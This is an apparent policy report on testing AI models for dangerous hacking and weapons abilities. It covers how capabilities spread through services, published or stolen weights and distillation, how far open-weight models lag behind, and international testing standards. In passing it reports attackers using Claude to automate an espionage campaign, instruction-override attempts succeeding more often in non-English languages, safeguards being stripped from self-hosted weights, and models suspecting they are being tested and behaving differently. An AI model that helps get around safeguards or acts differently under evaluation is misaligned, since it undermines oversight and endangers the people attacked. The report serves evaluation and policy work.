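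An average error of two points is impressive, but such a forecaster extrapolates from a model's past scores, so it needs test questions that already exist and can be marked. Many such questions exist for general knowledge and common sense, but far fewer for dangerous tasks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, no public test of writing exploits was hard enough to measure its ability.

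Developers do have some idea of what to expect, though. When the AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, it noted that earlier models had already been improving rapidly at hacking. Anyone following that trend could have expected a stronger model soon, but could not have predicted from it exactly which attacks the model would manage.

### Did Anthropic train Mythos to hack?

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. In its tests, Opus 4.6 almost never wrote a working exploit without help. A month later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview had written 181 working exploits in a test on the Firefox web browser, where Opus 4.6 had written two. They said that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos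 Preview to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at fixing flaws.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an essay published four days after that announcement, suggests instead that Anthropic had for the first time seriously trained a model on cyberattacks by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model makes many attempts and is rewarded for the successful ones. It suits hacking very well because a computer can automatically check whether an attack has worked. But the essay presents this as a suspicion, and Anthropic's statement contradicts it, although the word "explicitly" leaves open the possibility that, for instance, ordinary programming exercises included security problems.

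A later model provides better evidence. In July, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* said that the company had deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with the model's predecessor. Opus 5 still improved substantially at them. It came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but remained far behind at exploiting them. The announcement doesn't say whether Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 on such tasks, so the gap may show how much that training adds, or it may come only from other differences between the models.

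All of this depends on Anthropic's word, because outsiders can't inspect the training data. If Anthropic's account is accurate, there is strong evidence that general improvement can make a model better at finding flaws, and weaker evidence that it makes a model better at exploiting them. A rule against training models to hack would therefore not have stopped Opus 5 from becoming nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws.

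### What testers miss

Once a model exists, its developer can measure its abilities instead of forecasting them, but testers look only for dangers they have thought of. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of a language model that has also learned from genetic data. It might identify biological threats that human experts overlook, and which would therefore not be on any list of known threats to test for.

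A model may also succeed in a way its testers did not expect. ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks based on real flaws that have since been repaired, gives a model two hours to exploit a particular flaw. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded in 226 tasks, but used the intended flaw in only 157 of them. Testers who counted only attacks through the intended flaw would have missed almost a third of the successful ones.

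Testers may underestimate what a model can do when they take a tool away. In one harmless test, Anthropic asked Opus 5 to rebuild a machine part from a drawing but gave it no way to view the drawing directly. The model wrote its own software to extract the shapes from the image data and rebuilt the part. A tester might well have assumed beforehand that it couldn't do the task.

Tests also become too easy. Mythos Preview scored so highly on Anthropic's existing hacking tests that Carlini and colleagues began testing whether it could find unknown flaws in real software. They also did this because a model tested on an old flaw may reproduce a memorized solution, so its score overstates its skill. Since 2023, the AI Security Institute has had to move from chat questions to hacking puzzles and then to simulated attacks on whole networks because models kept improving.

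Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real use. The blog monkfrom.earth reports such suspicion in Mythos Preview.

### Improvements after the test

A test result applies to a model with particular instructions, tools and surrounding software. Users can change all of these later without training a new model. The software, often called a scaffold, might break a task into parts, let the model run programs, or have it try again after a mistake.

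Barnett and Thiergart describe an early test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common type of memory flaw. A Google project called Naptime then gave the model a better scaffold, and the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Its weights had not changed, so the low score came from the way the first testers used the model.

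Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put many such improvements on one scale. For each technique, they estimated how many times as much training compute the same kind of model would need to reach the same score without it, and called this multiple the "compute-equivalent gain". If a model with a new tool performs as well as one trained with five times as much compute, the tool's gain is five.

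"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining", a 2023 paper, reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training. Most of the techniques raised test performance by as much as training with more than five times the compute would have, and some were equivalent to more than 20 times the compute. Asking a model to reason step by step was equivalent to more than nine times the compute on many tests. It required no extra training, although each answer cost about ten times as much to produce. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and mathematics, even though GPT-3 was about 26 times larger. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as Toolformer's original training.

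Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers rather than running experiments. Most of the gains were specific to one kind of task, so a gain of 20 in mathematics doesn't make a model 20 times better in general. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so we can't use the 2023 figures to estimate how much improvement is still to come.

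Newer results suggest that tests can still miss some of a model's abilities. ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, requires a model to write a complete exploit. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview gained full control through 21 of the flaws, while no other model did so through any of them with the standard scaffold. Another model succeeded with two, but only with a proprietary scaffold. Two successes are few, but testing that model with the standard scaffold alone would have shown none.

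A model can also change. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (May 2026) reports that British testers saw hacking performance improve within a single version of a model. A test result may therefore be out of date even if the model's name hasn't changed.

### How much a failed test shows

Many tests give a model only a few attempts at each task, while an attacker may be able to make hundreds. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw, which was 27 years old, cost less than $50, but they couldn't have known in advance which run that would be.

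Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 87%, because the chance of 100 failures in a row is 0.98^100, or about 13%. A tester who tries only 50 times has about a 36% chance of seeing no success.

Now suppose the tester doesn't know the true rate and sees 50 failures in 50 attempts. If the true rate were about 6%, that result would still happen about one time in twenty, so by the usual statistical standard the test can't rule out a rate of 6%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of attempts.

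| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest success rate the result can't rule out | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The calculation assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. How much a low success rate matters also depends on the attack. Someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can try again cheaply and can often check automatically whether an attempt worked. Someone who has broken into a guarded network may be caught after one mistake, and someone trying to make a weapon has to pay for materials each time. Rare successes are therefore most worrying in hacking, especially in the search for flaws.

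More attempts narrow the range of plausible success rates, but only for the same model with the same instructions and tools. Even 3,000 failures with poor instructions and tools are very little evidence of how the model would perform with good ones.

### A minimum without a maximum

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no method can distinguish these two cases, so tests can establish a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum. A model that is moderately good at each part of a task might also learn the rest from documents that a user supplies. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff have proposed an international halt to the development of more powerful AI,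 but a developer that wanted to release its models quickly would face the same problem.

To assess the risk of misuse by people, testers need to get more out of the model than attackers could, but they don't need to find the most the model can do. Developers have an advantage because they can hire experts, test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and fine-tune it for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think good testers can probably outperform amateurs, but they doubt that testers can match a state's resources. Developers also lose most of their advantage if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them, because attackers can then fine-tune the model too. Even careful testers can't try the model with tools that don't exist yet, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out that those tools might include newer models.

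Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a safety buffer by taking precautions before a model reaches the level that testers consider dangerous. This works only if weaker signs of the ability appear early enough. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the dangerous ability might follow those signs before the next test, or appear at the same time as them.

Developers had some warning of models' hacking abilities, but not much. In the first months of 2026, Opus 4.6 could find serious software flaws but could rarely exploit them. By April, Mythos Preview could do both. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't tighten the safeguards afterwards, so its safety buffer has to cover every improvement anyone might make later.

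## How do capabilities spread from one developer to many?

When a developer finishes training a frontier model, only the developer's staff can use it. Outsiders can gain its capabilities by using the developer's service, downloading or stealing the weights, or building a similar model themselves. How fast the capabilities spread, and whether anyone can reverse the spread, depends on which of these methods outsiders use.

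### Misuse of a company's service

A customer with an ordinary account can use a model's capabilities on the day it is released. The customer needs no chips and no knowledge of how to train a model, but the developer's safeguards limit what the model will help with. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that some services also let customers fine-tune the model. Even then, the weights stay on the developer's servers.

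Determined users sometimes get a great deal of help despite a model's safeguards. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, the attackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of their operations, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. But a developer that notices misuse can largely undo this kind of spread by closing the accounts and tightening the safeguards for all its customers at once. It still can't recover stolen data, and a banned user may come back under another name.

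### Publication of weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it within hours. The largest open-weight models need several specialised chips, but people can rent them or pay a hosting company to run the model. Running costs are low. AISI estimated that, at the developers' list prices, one long simulated attack on a company's network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. People who want to run a comparable model on their own computer have to wait a little longer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

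A determined user can get around the safeguards on downloaded weights by leaving out the filters and altering the weights. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to manipulate through clever wording than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but noted that people who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust. Licence terms that forbid harmful use have little effect on someone who already plans to commit a crime.

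Nobody can recall published weights. The developer can delete its own copy and a court can order a website to do the same, but people will have saved the files on private computers and shared them elsewhere. National borders also do little to stop the files from spreading. China bans Hugging Face, the main Western site for sharing models, yet 41% of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies, according to Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper in The Wire China.

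The developer's decision to publish is therefore the last point at which anyone can stop the spread. Outsiders can sometimes test a model shortly before its weights are published. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, British and American government testers examined its hacking ability and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They could warn defenders, but neither had authority over a company in Beijing.

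### Theft of weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets its full abilities without the safeguards that protect the service. The theft could happen as soon as training ends, and the thief might take a model that the developer had judged too dangerous to release. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. They would have to get past the developer's security, move very large files undetected, and then have enough chips to run the model.

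How far a stolen model spreads depends on who stole it. An intelligence service would probably keep the model secret, so only one more state would have it. A criminal or an activist might post the weights online, which has the same effect as publication. Meta lost control of its LLaMA weights when they were leaked online in 2023, although the people who leaked them had probably received them legitimately. Theft is as hard to reverse as publication. A developer may never learn of a theft because it still has its own copy, so the lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none have happened.

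### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can take weeks or months, and it mainly helps companies that already have a good model and the chips to improve it. Smaller groups can use distillation to make an open-weight model better at a narrow task.

A company distilling a model can train only on the output it receives, so leading developers hide much of the model's reasoning (the intermediate steps it writes before answering), which is especially useful for training. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's service that let researchers move this reasoning between models, which could have made distillation cheaper.

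Outsiders rarely know whether a company has distilled another developer's model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not reply to Axios' questions. GPT-5.5 had been available for less than eight weeks when GLM-5.2 came out, so any distillation from it would have had to be fast. It would also have been incomplete, because government testers found that GLM-5.2 performed like American models released between November 2025 and February 2026, well before GPT-5.5.

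A developer can block accounts that send suspiciously many questions to its model, but it can't remove what another model has already learned from the answers. Safeguards help somewhat, because a rival can't train on answers that the developer's model refuses to give. But they don't stop the rival from copying general programming skill, which also makes a model better at finding software flaws.

### Movement of staff and ideas

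Researchers who change jobs take with them their knowledge of which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed. Their new employer may benefit within weeks, but it still needs data and chips to use that knowledge. Contracts and trade-secret law can deter researchers from taking documents but can't make them forget what they learned.

Job moves between companies have become a more important way for capabilities to spread as companies publish less. In 2019 OpenAI described the design, data and training methods of its GPT-2 model, but in 2023 it disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues wrote that efficiency improvements now spread mainly through employees who switch companies. These improvements can also leak, or other developers can discover them independently.

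People also move between countries. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States fell by 89%. This suggests that more researchers are building their careers outside the United States, though it doesn't show that any are taking American methods abroad.

### Independent development as costs fall

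Even without access to the first model, other developers can eventually build one as good, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, if training a model takes C units of computation today, training an equally good one will take C/6^t units after t years.

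Computing power also gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which would divide the cost of a training run by another 1.4 each year. The table applies both rates to a run that costs $600 million.

| Years later | Cost with better algorithms | Cost with better algorithms and cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $600 million | $600 million |
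| 1 | $100 million | $71 million |
| 2 | $17 million | $8 million |
| 3 | $3 million | $1 million |

On these figures, a university department could afford a run that only a few companies could afford three years earlier. The actual cost would be higher, because the table leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, and a newcomer may not know the best methods.

The rate is also uncertain. Pilz and colleagues give two older examples in which costs fell more slowly, even counting the savings from cheaper chips. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. Matching GPT-3 became about ten times cheaper in two years, or roughly threefold a year. At a threefold rate, the $600 million run would still cost $22 million after three years. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per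 year* suggests that efficiency could rise sixtyfold a year for developers who are catching up, which would cut the cost to $10 million after one year. One objection raised in discussion of the post was that this rate is too high.

Independent development helps rich companies and states first, usually within months, and smaller groups later. Nobody can undo it, though a shortage of chips can slow it. McGuire says in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Chinese companies also use American chips, so export controls affect how fast they can catch up.

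The cost of running a model also determines how much people can do with it once they have it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that cost $50,000 when a model first managed it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

The cost of solving problems with AI has fallen at very different rates on different tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which it fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only about threefold on another, so an average is a poor guide to any particular ability. But if the cost of searching software for flaws fell tenfold in a year, the thousand runs on OpenBSD that cost Anthropic just under $20,000 would then cost about $2,000. Epoch AI warns that such falls may slow, partly because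 some abilities probably require a model above a certain size.

### Why cheaper training also helps the leaders

Falling costs don't necessarily let followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money a developer spends on training compute and f is how efficiently that money becomes performance. As f improves, a developer can reach a given level of performance for less money, which they call the access effect, and the same spending buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect.

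In the example above, a rival could match the $600 million model after a year for $100 million. But the leader could then spend another $600 million and get a model that would have cost $3.6 billion with the old methods. Pilz and colleagues describe a capability passing from a large company to a medium-sized one and finally to an individual, while the large company moves on to new capabilities. Leaders have also increased their spending and kept their best methods secret, which both lengthen their lead. Followers catch up fully only where further progress stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits, for instance, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s.

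A model that trails the leaders can still do damage, because the damage depends on the model's own abilities and on how well its targets defend themselves. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, which trailed the best closed models. The model turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

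Leading developers may be able to use their better models to repair such flaws first. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Some biological AI tools also take little computing power to train. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold took about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, so a small group might not have to wait years for training to become affordable.

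### How far behind are the followers?

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the time between their releases. To measure general ability, Epoch AI combined many tests into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months.

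This method favors open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of its test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in as few as 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Open-weight models were 8 index points behind a frontier that Epoch AI found had been rising by 14 points a year, which gives a similar lag of about seven months.

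AISI measured hacking ability by giving each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It also used the same 32-step simulated attack on which it had tested Mythos Preview. CAISI used its own tests. The table shows the results alongside Epoch AI's.

| Tester and ability | Open-weight model | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general, May 2026 | Best available each day | Leading models of earlier dates | 4 months on average, 6 on the stricter test |
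| CAISI, general, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Leading closed models | 6 to 7 months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which in AISI's December test performed about as well as the roughly five-month-old Mythos 5, fits this range.

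A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In July, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI also ran ExploitBench, the test built on 41 flaws in Chrome. Kimi K3 did not gain full control through any of the flaws, while the best models did so through an average of 20. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro only four months later.

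The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. Developers can tune their models to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models* finds that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best ones. On the other hand, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

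Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are similar to those of the gap between closed and open-weight models, because the best open-weight models are Chinese, though some Chinese models are closed. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones on its general index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in its spring 2026 evaluation. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a possible lag of up to nine months.

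It isn't clear whether this gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's finding that the gap is widening with an index by the company Artificial Analysis, which shows the gap staying roughly constant. The article also suggests that CAISI, as a government body, may have a political agenda. But CAISI's later result for GLM-5.2 implies a lag of only six months.

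Some reports make the gap sound much smaller because they compare scores instead of dates. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and Alibaba's had 1,449. By the standard formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. Many voters ask everyday questions that both models answer well, so a narrow gap in votes is compatible with a long lag in hacking. AISI cautions that the hacking results don't carry over to other dangers, and the lag for help with biological weapons could be shorter or longer.

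## Can countries share one way of testing models?

Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI each measured how far open-weight models lag behind with its own tests, so their figures are only roughly comparable. But if an agreement between governments required precautions once a model reached a certain level of ability, two governments testing the same model would have to agree on whether it had reached that level.

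A group of government testing institutes has been working on common methods since November 2024. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

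### One test from start to finish

Suppose several governments want to know when a model would let unskilled criminals break into companies' networks. They first describe the harm, because the test they need depends on who attacks, whom they attack and what they achieve. In this example, a few people who can run ordinary hacking software but can't find new weaknesses themselves take over a medium-sized company's network and steal its customer data.

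The governments then turn the description into a capability threshold, such as the model carrying out the whole attack without an expert's help in at least one of five attempts. Testing can't determine that figure, because it depends on how much risk the governments judge acceptable. One in five would be too high if criminals could cheaply try to attack a hundred companies.

Nobody can run the test on a real company, so testers choose tasks that stand in for the attack. Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, tests separate skills and works well as a first screening. A simulated network, like the 32-step one AISI used to test Mythos Preview, also tests whether a model can combine those skills. That brings it closer to the threshold, especially if it has active defenders. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers,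 recommends writing down in advance what a test measures and what it leaves out.

Next, the testers try to bring out the model's best performance. They use a version that doesn't refuse, give it suitable tools, and adjust the instructions and the amount of reasoning it does. They mustn't make these adjustments using the final test tasks, or the settings may suit only those tasks. NAAIMES counts this among the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five tasks for a first look, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With Cybench, that would leave only eight to twelve tasks for the final score. Even a good result shows only the minimum that the model can do.

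The testers also need a baseline for comparison. To measure uplift, they could have people like the imagined attackers try to take over the simulated network with and without the model. For a model that works alone, they could record how long skilled people need for the same tasks. METR does this with software tasks. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) reports that in May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an expert about 17 hours. METR added that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

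Finally, somebody has to decide how to respond to the results, preferably before they come in. Suppose the model takes over the network in three attempts out of ten, as Mythos Preview did in AISI's simulated attack. Its estimated success rate is 30%, above the 20% threshold. But with so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so the true rate could well be below the threshold. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would give an interval of about 21% to 40%, with the lower end just above the threshold.

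After ten attempts, the verdict depends on what testers have to prove. If precautions are required only once testers have shown that a model exceeds the threshold, the developer may release it as it is. If precautions are required until testers have shown that it doesn't, the developer must first strengthen its safeguards or keep the weights private. Ten attempts could never clear a model under this stricter rule, because a model with a 20% success rate would still fail all ten about one time in nine. Ruling out a 20% success rate by the usual standard would take 14 straight failures. Two governments that hadn't agreed on which rule to use could run identical tests and reach opposite verdicts.

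### Whose thresholds?

At present, companies set most thresholds themselves. METR collected the wording of these thresholds in December 2025, and some companies have changed theirs since. The table compares five thresholds for biological weapons, most of which also cover chemical or other weapons.

| Company | Who receives the help | What the model enables | Baseline in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
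| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining a weapon and using it | None |
| OpenAI | People with a basic background in a relevant field | Making a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Attackers with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
| Microsoft | People with, for example, a science education | Developing and delivering a known threat | None |
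| Magic | Non-experts | Making an agent that could cause a pandemic | None |

These differences could change whether a model is judged to cross a threshold. A model that helped beginners make a known agent but not use it would cross OpenAI's threshold and fall short of Anthropic's. The baseline matters even more. OpenAI's is fixed at 2021, so the measured uplift grows as models improve. If each developer compared its new model with the best one already available, as Reflection did with Kimi K3, every release might show only a little uplift, even while beginners became far more capable over several releases. Comparing a model with existing ones helps in deciding whether its release makes things worse, but a fixed baseline would be better for an international threshold.

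The policies also cover different dangers. Of the twelve companies, only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation or persuasion as a risk, although the experimental evidence of an effect is stronger for these than for weapons. xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical test scores, while most of the others described abilities in words and left more to judgement.

A company can also change its own threshold. According to Bello, Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that a new model met its chemical and biological threshold if the wording was read very literally. The company said the model did not pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture, and it rewrote the threshold in May. The old wording may have been poor, and a standard that nobody could correct would be worse, but the company that decided the wording was wrong also had a model to sell.

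Governments mostly require companies to have thresholds without saying where these should lie. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do. Each company chooses its own levels, but at least one must be a level the model hasn't reached. The code is stricter about the tests, whose results must be reproducible and hold outside the test setting. The EU's AI Act also presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, but this measures the computation used in training rather than what the model can do. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they define and assess their thresholds.

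The US federal government relies on voluntary testing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. CAISI has also drafted best practices for automated tests, which its parent agency, NIST (2026), released for public comment. American and British methods are already close, since NAAIMES based its guide largely on CAISI's draft and refers testers to AISI's protocol for dividing tasks into tuning and final sets.

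There is less common ground with China. Its 2023 rules on generative AI exempt unreleased systems, although an earlier draft covered them. Chinese researchers do test for dangerous abilities, but their findings have conflicted. In 2024 a team at Fudan University found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it, according to Bello. The two teams may have defined self-replication differently or given the models different tools. Governments relying on different teams would have reached opposite conclusions about the same models.

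### Three joint exercises

The network's institutes have tried to find out why such differences arise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the three joint exercises the network had published by November 2026. All three were meant to improve methods, and none tested whether a model had crossed a dangerous-capability threshold.

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the model's scores from each team on school arithmetic and on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The reading score, F1, combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.

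| Team | Arithmetic, % correct | Reading, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 at first, 96.2 after corrections | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The gap in arithmetic scores came from unintended differences in how the teams ran the test. When they shared their code and read the model's answers together, they found they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning and had extracted its final answers differently. After they corrected these differences, the scores nearly matched.

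The reading scores differed because the American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the others gave it basic ones. No team made a mistake, but if the threshold had been 80, only the Americans would have reported that the model crossed it. The American team also tested the model in 14 languages, and it did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

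The second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The requests concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. On average, reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and sometimes much weaker. In Japan's own tests, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

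A third model graded the answers, and people then checked its grades. They disagreed with it on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. In one Japanese set of 400 answers, human reviewers rejected 81, and the grading model had accepted 40 of those. It never rejected an answer that the reviewers accepted, so all its mistakes made the tested model look safer. It often accepted answers that began with a warning but went on to give harmful advice.

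People also disagreed with one another. The English reviewer thought an answer about how to disable copyright protection was too vague to be useful, but the French reviewer thought someone could act on a similar answer in French. Canada's team pointed out that a request to copy T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was no longer a test of piracy in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired. Such differences are hard to remove because laws and customs vary between countries.

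The exercise also tested hacking. Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench and on an unpublished French set of tasks, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). This time the institutes agreed on instructions and software beforehand, which saved much of the work of reconciling results afterwards.

In the third exercise, published in July 2025, participants tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Singapore led tests for fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one model's best pass rate in any language was about 57% and the other's was about 35%. These pass rates overstate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool wrongly. The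 two models used to grade the agents disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of cases.

Britain led the hacking part, in which teams from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 easier tasks. According to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the teams began with identical settings and then changed one at a time. The choice of task set affected the scores far more than anything else. One model also did worse when the testers raised its temperature, a setting that makes its outputs more random. The full report identifies this model as Model E, but AISI's summary identifies it as Model F.

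Settings may matter more than these results suggest, because both models solved few Cybench tasks under any conditions and a stronger model might make better use of extra time or tools. GPT-4 Turbo did when Google's Naptime project gave it a better scaffold. Still, hacking tests are easier to score than tests of harmful answers, because a computer can check whether an attack worked without anyone having to judge the tone of a reply. A common standard would therefore be easiest to start with hacking.

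### What a common standard has to fix

The NAAIMES guide of July 2026 is the closest thing so far to a common standard, but it covers only automated tests in which a model answers questions. It leaves out tests of agents, tests of safeguards and studies of human uplift, which matter most for dangerous capabilities. It also gives no advice on interpreting results. The institutes plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

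Testers need to record the exact version of the model and of the test. They also need to record who hosts the model, because a hosting company may run a compressed copy that performs worse. NAAIMES recommends giving tests version numbers, as software has, so that a change in the tasks isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

Identical instructions aren't always fair, because wording that works well for one model may work poorly for another. NAAIMES therefore asks for identical scoring but lets testers adapt the instructions when they want to find out what a model can do. A standard could instead fix the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities, such as the hours of expert work and the amount of text the model may produce. In the third exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens led to almost no additional successes. UK AISI advises testers to find the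 point where extra tokens stop helping before they set the limit, because that point may be higher for better models.

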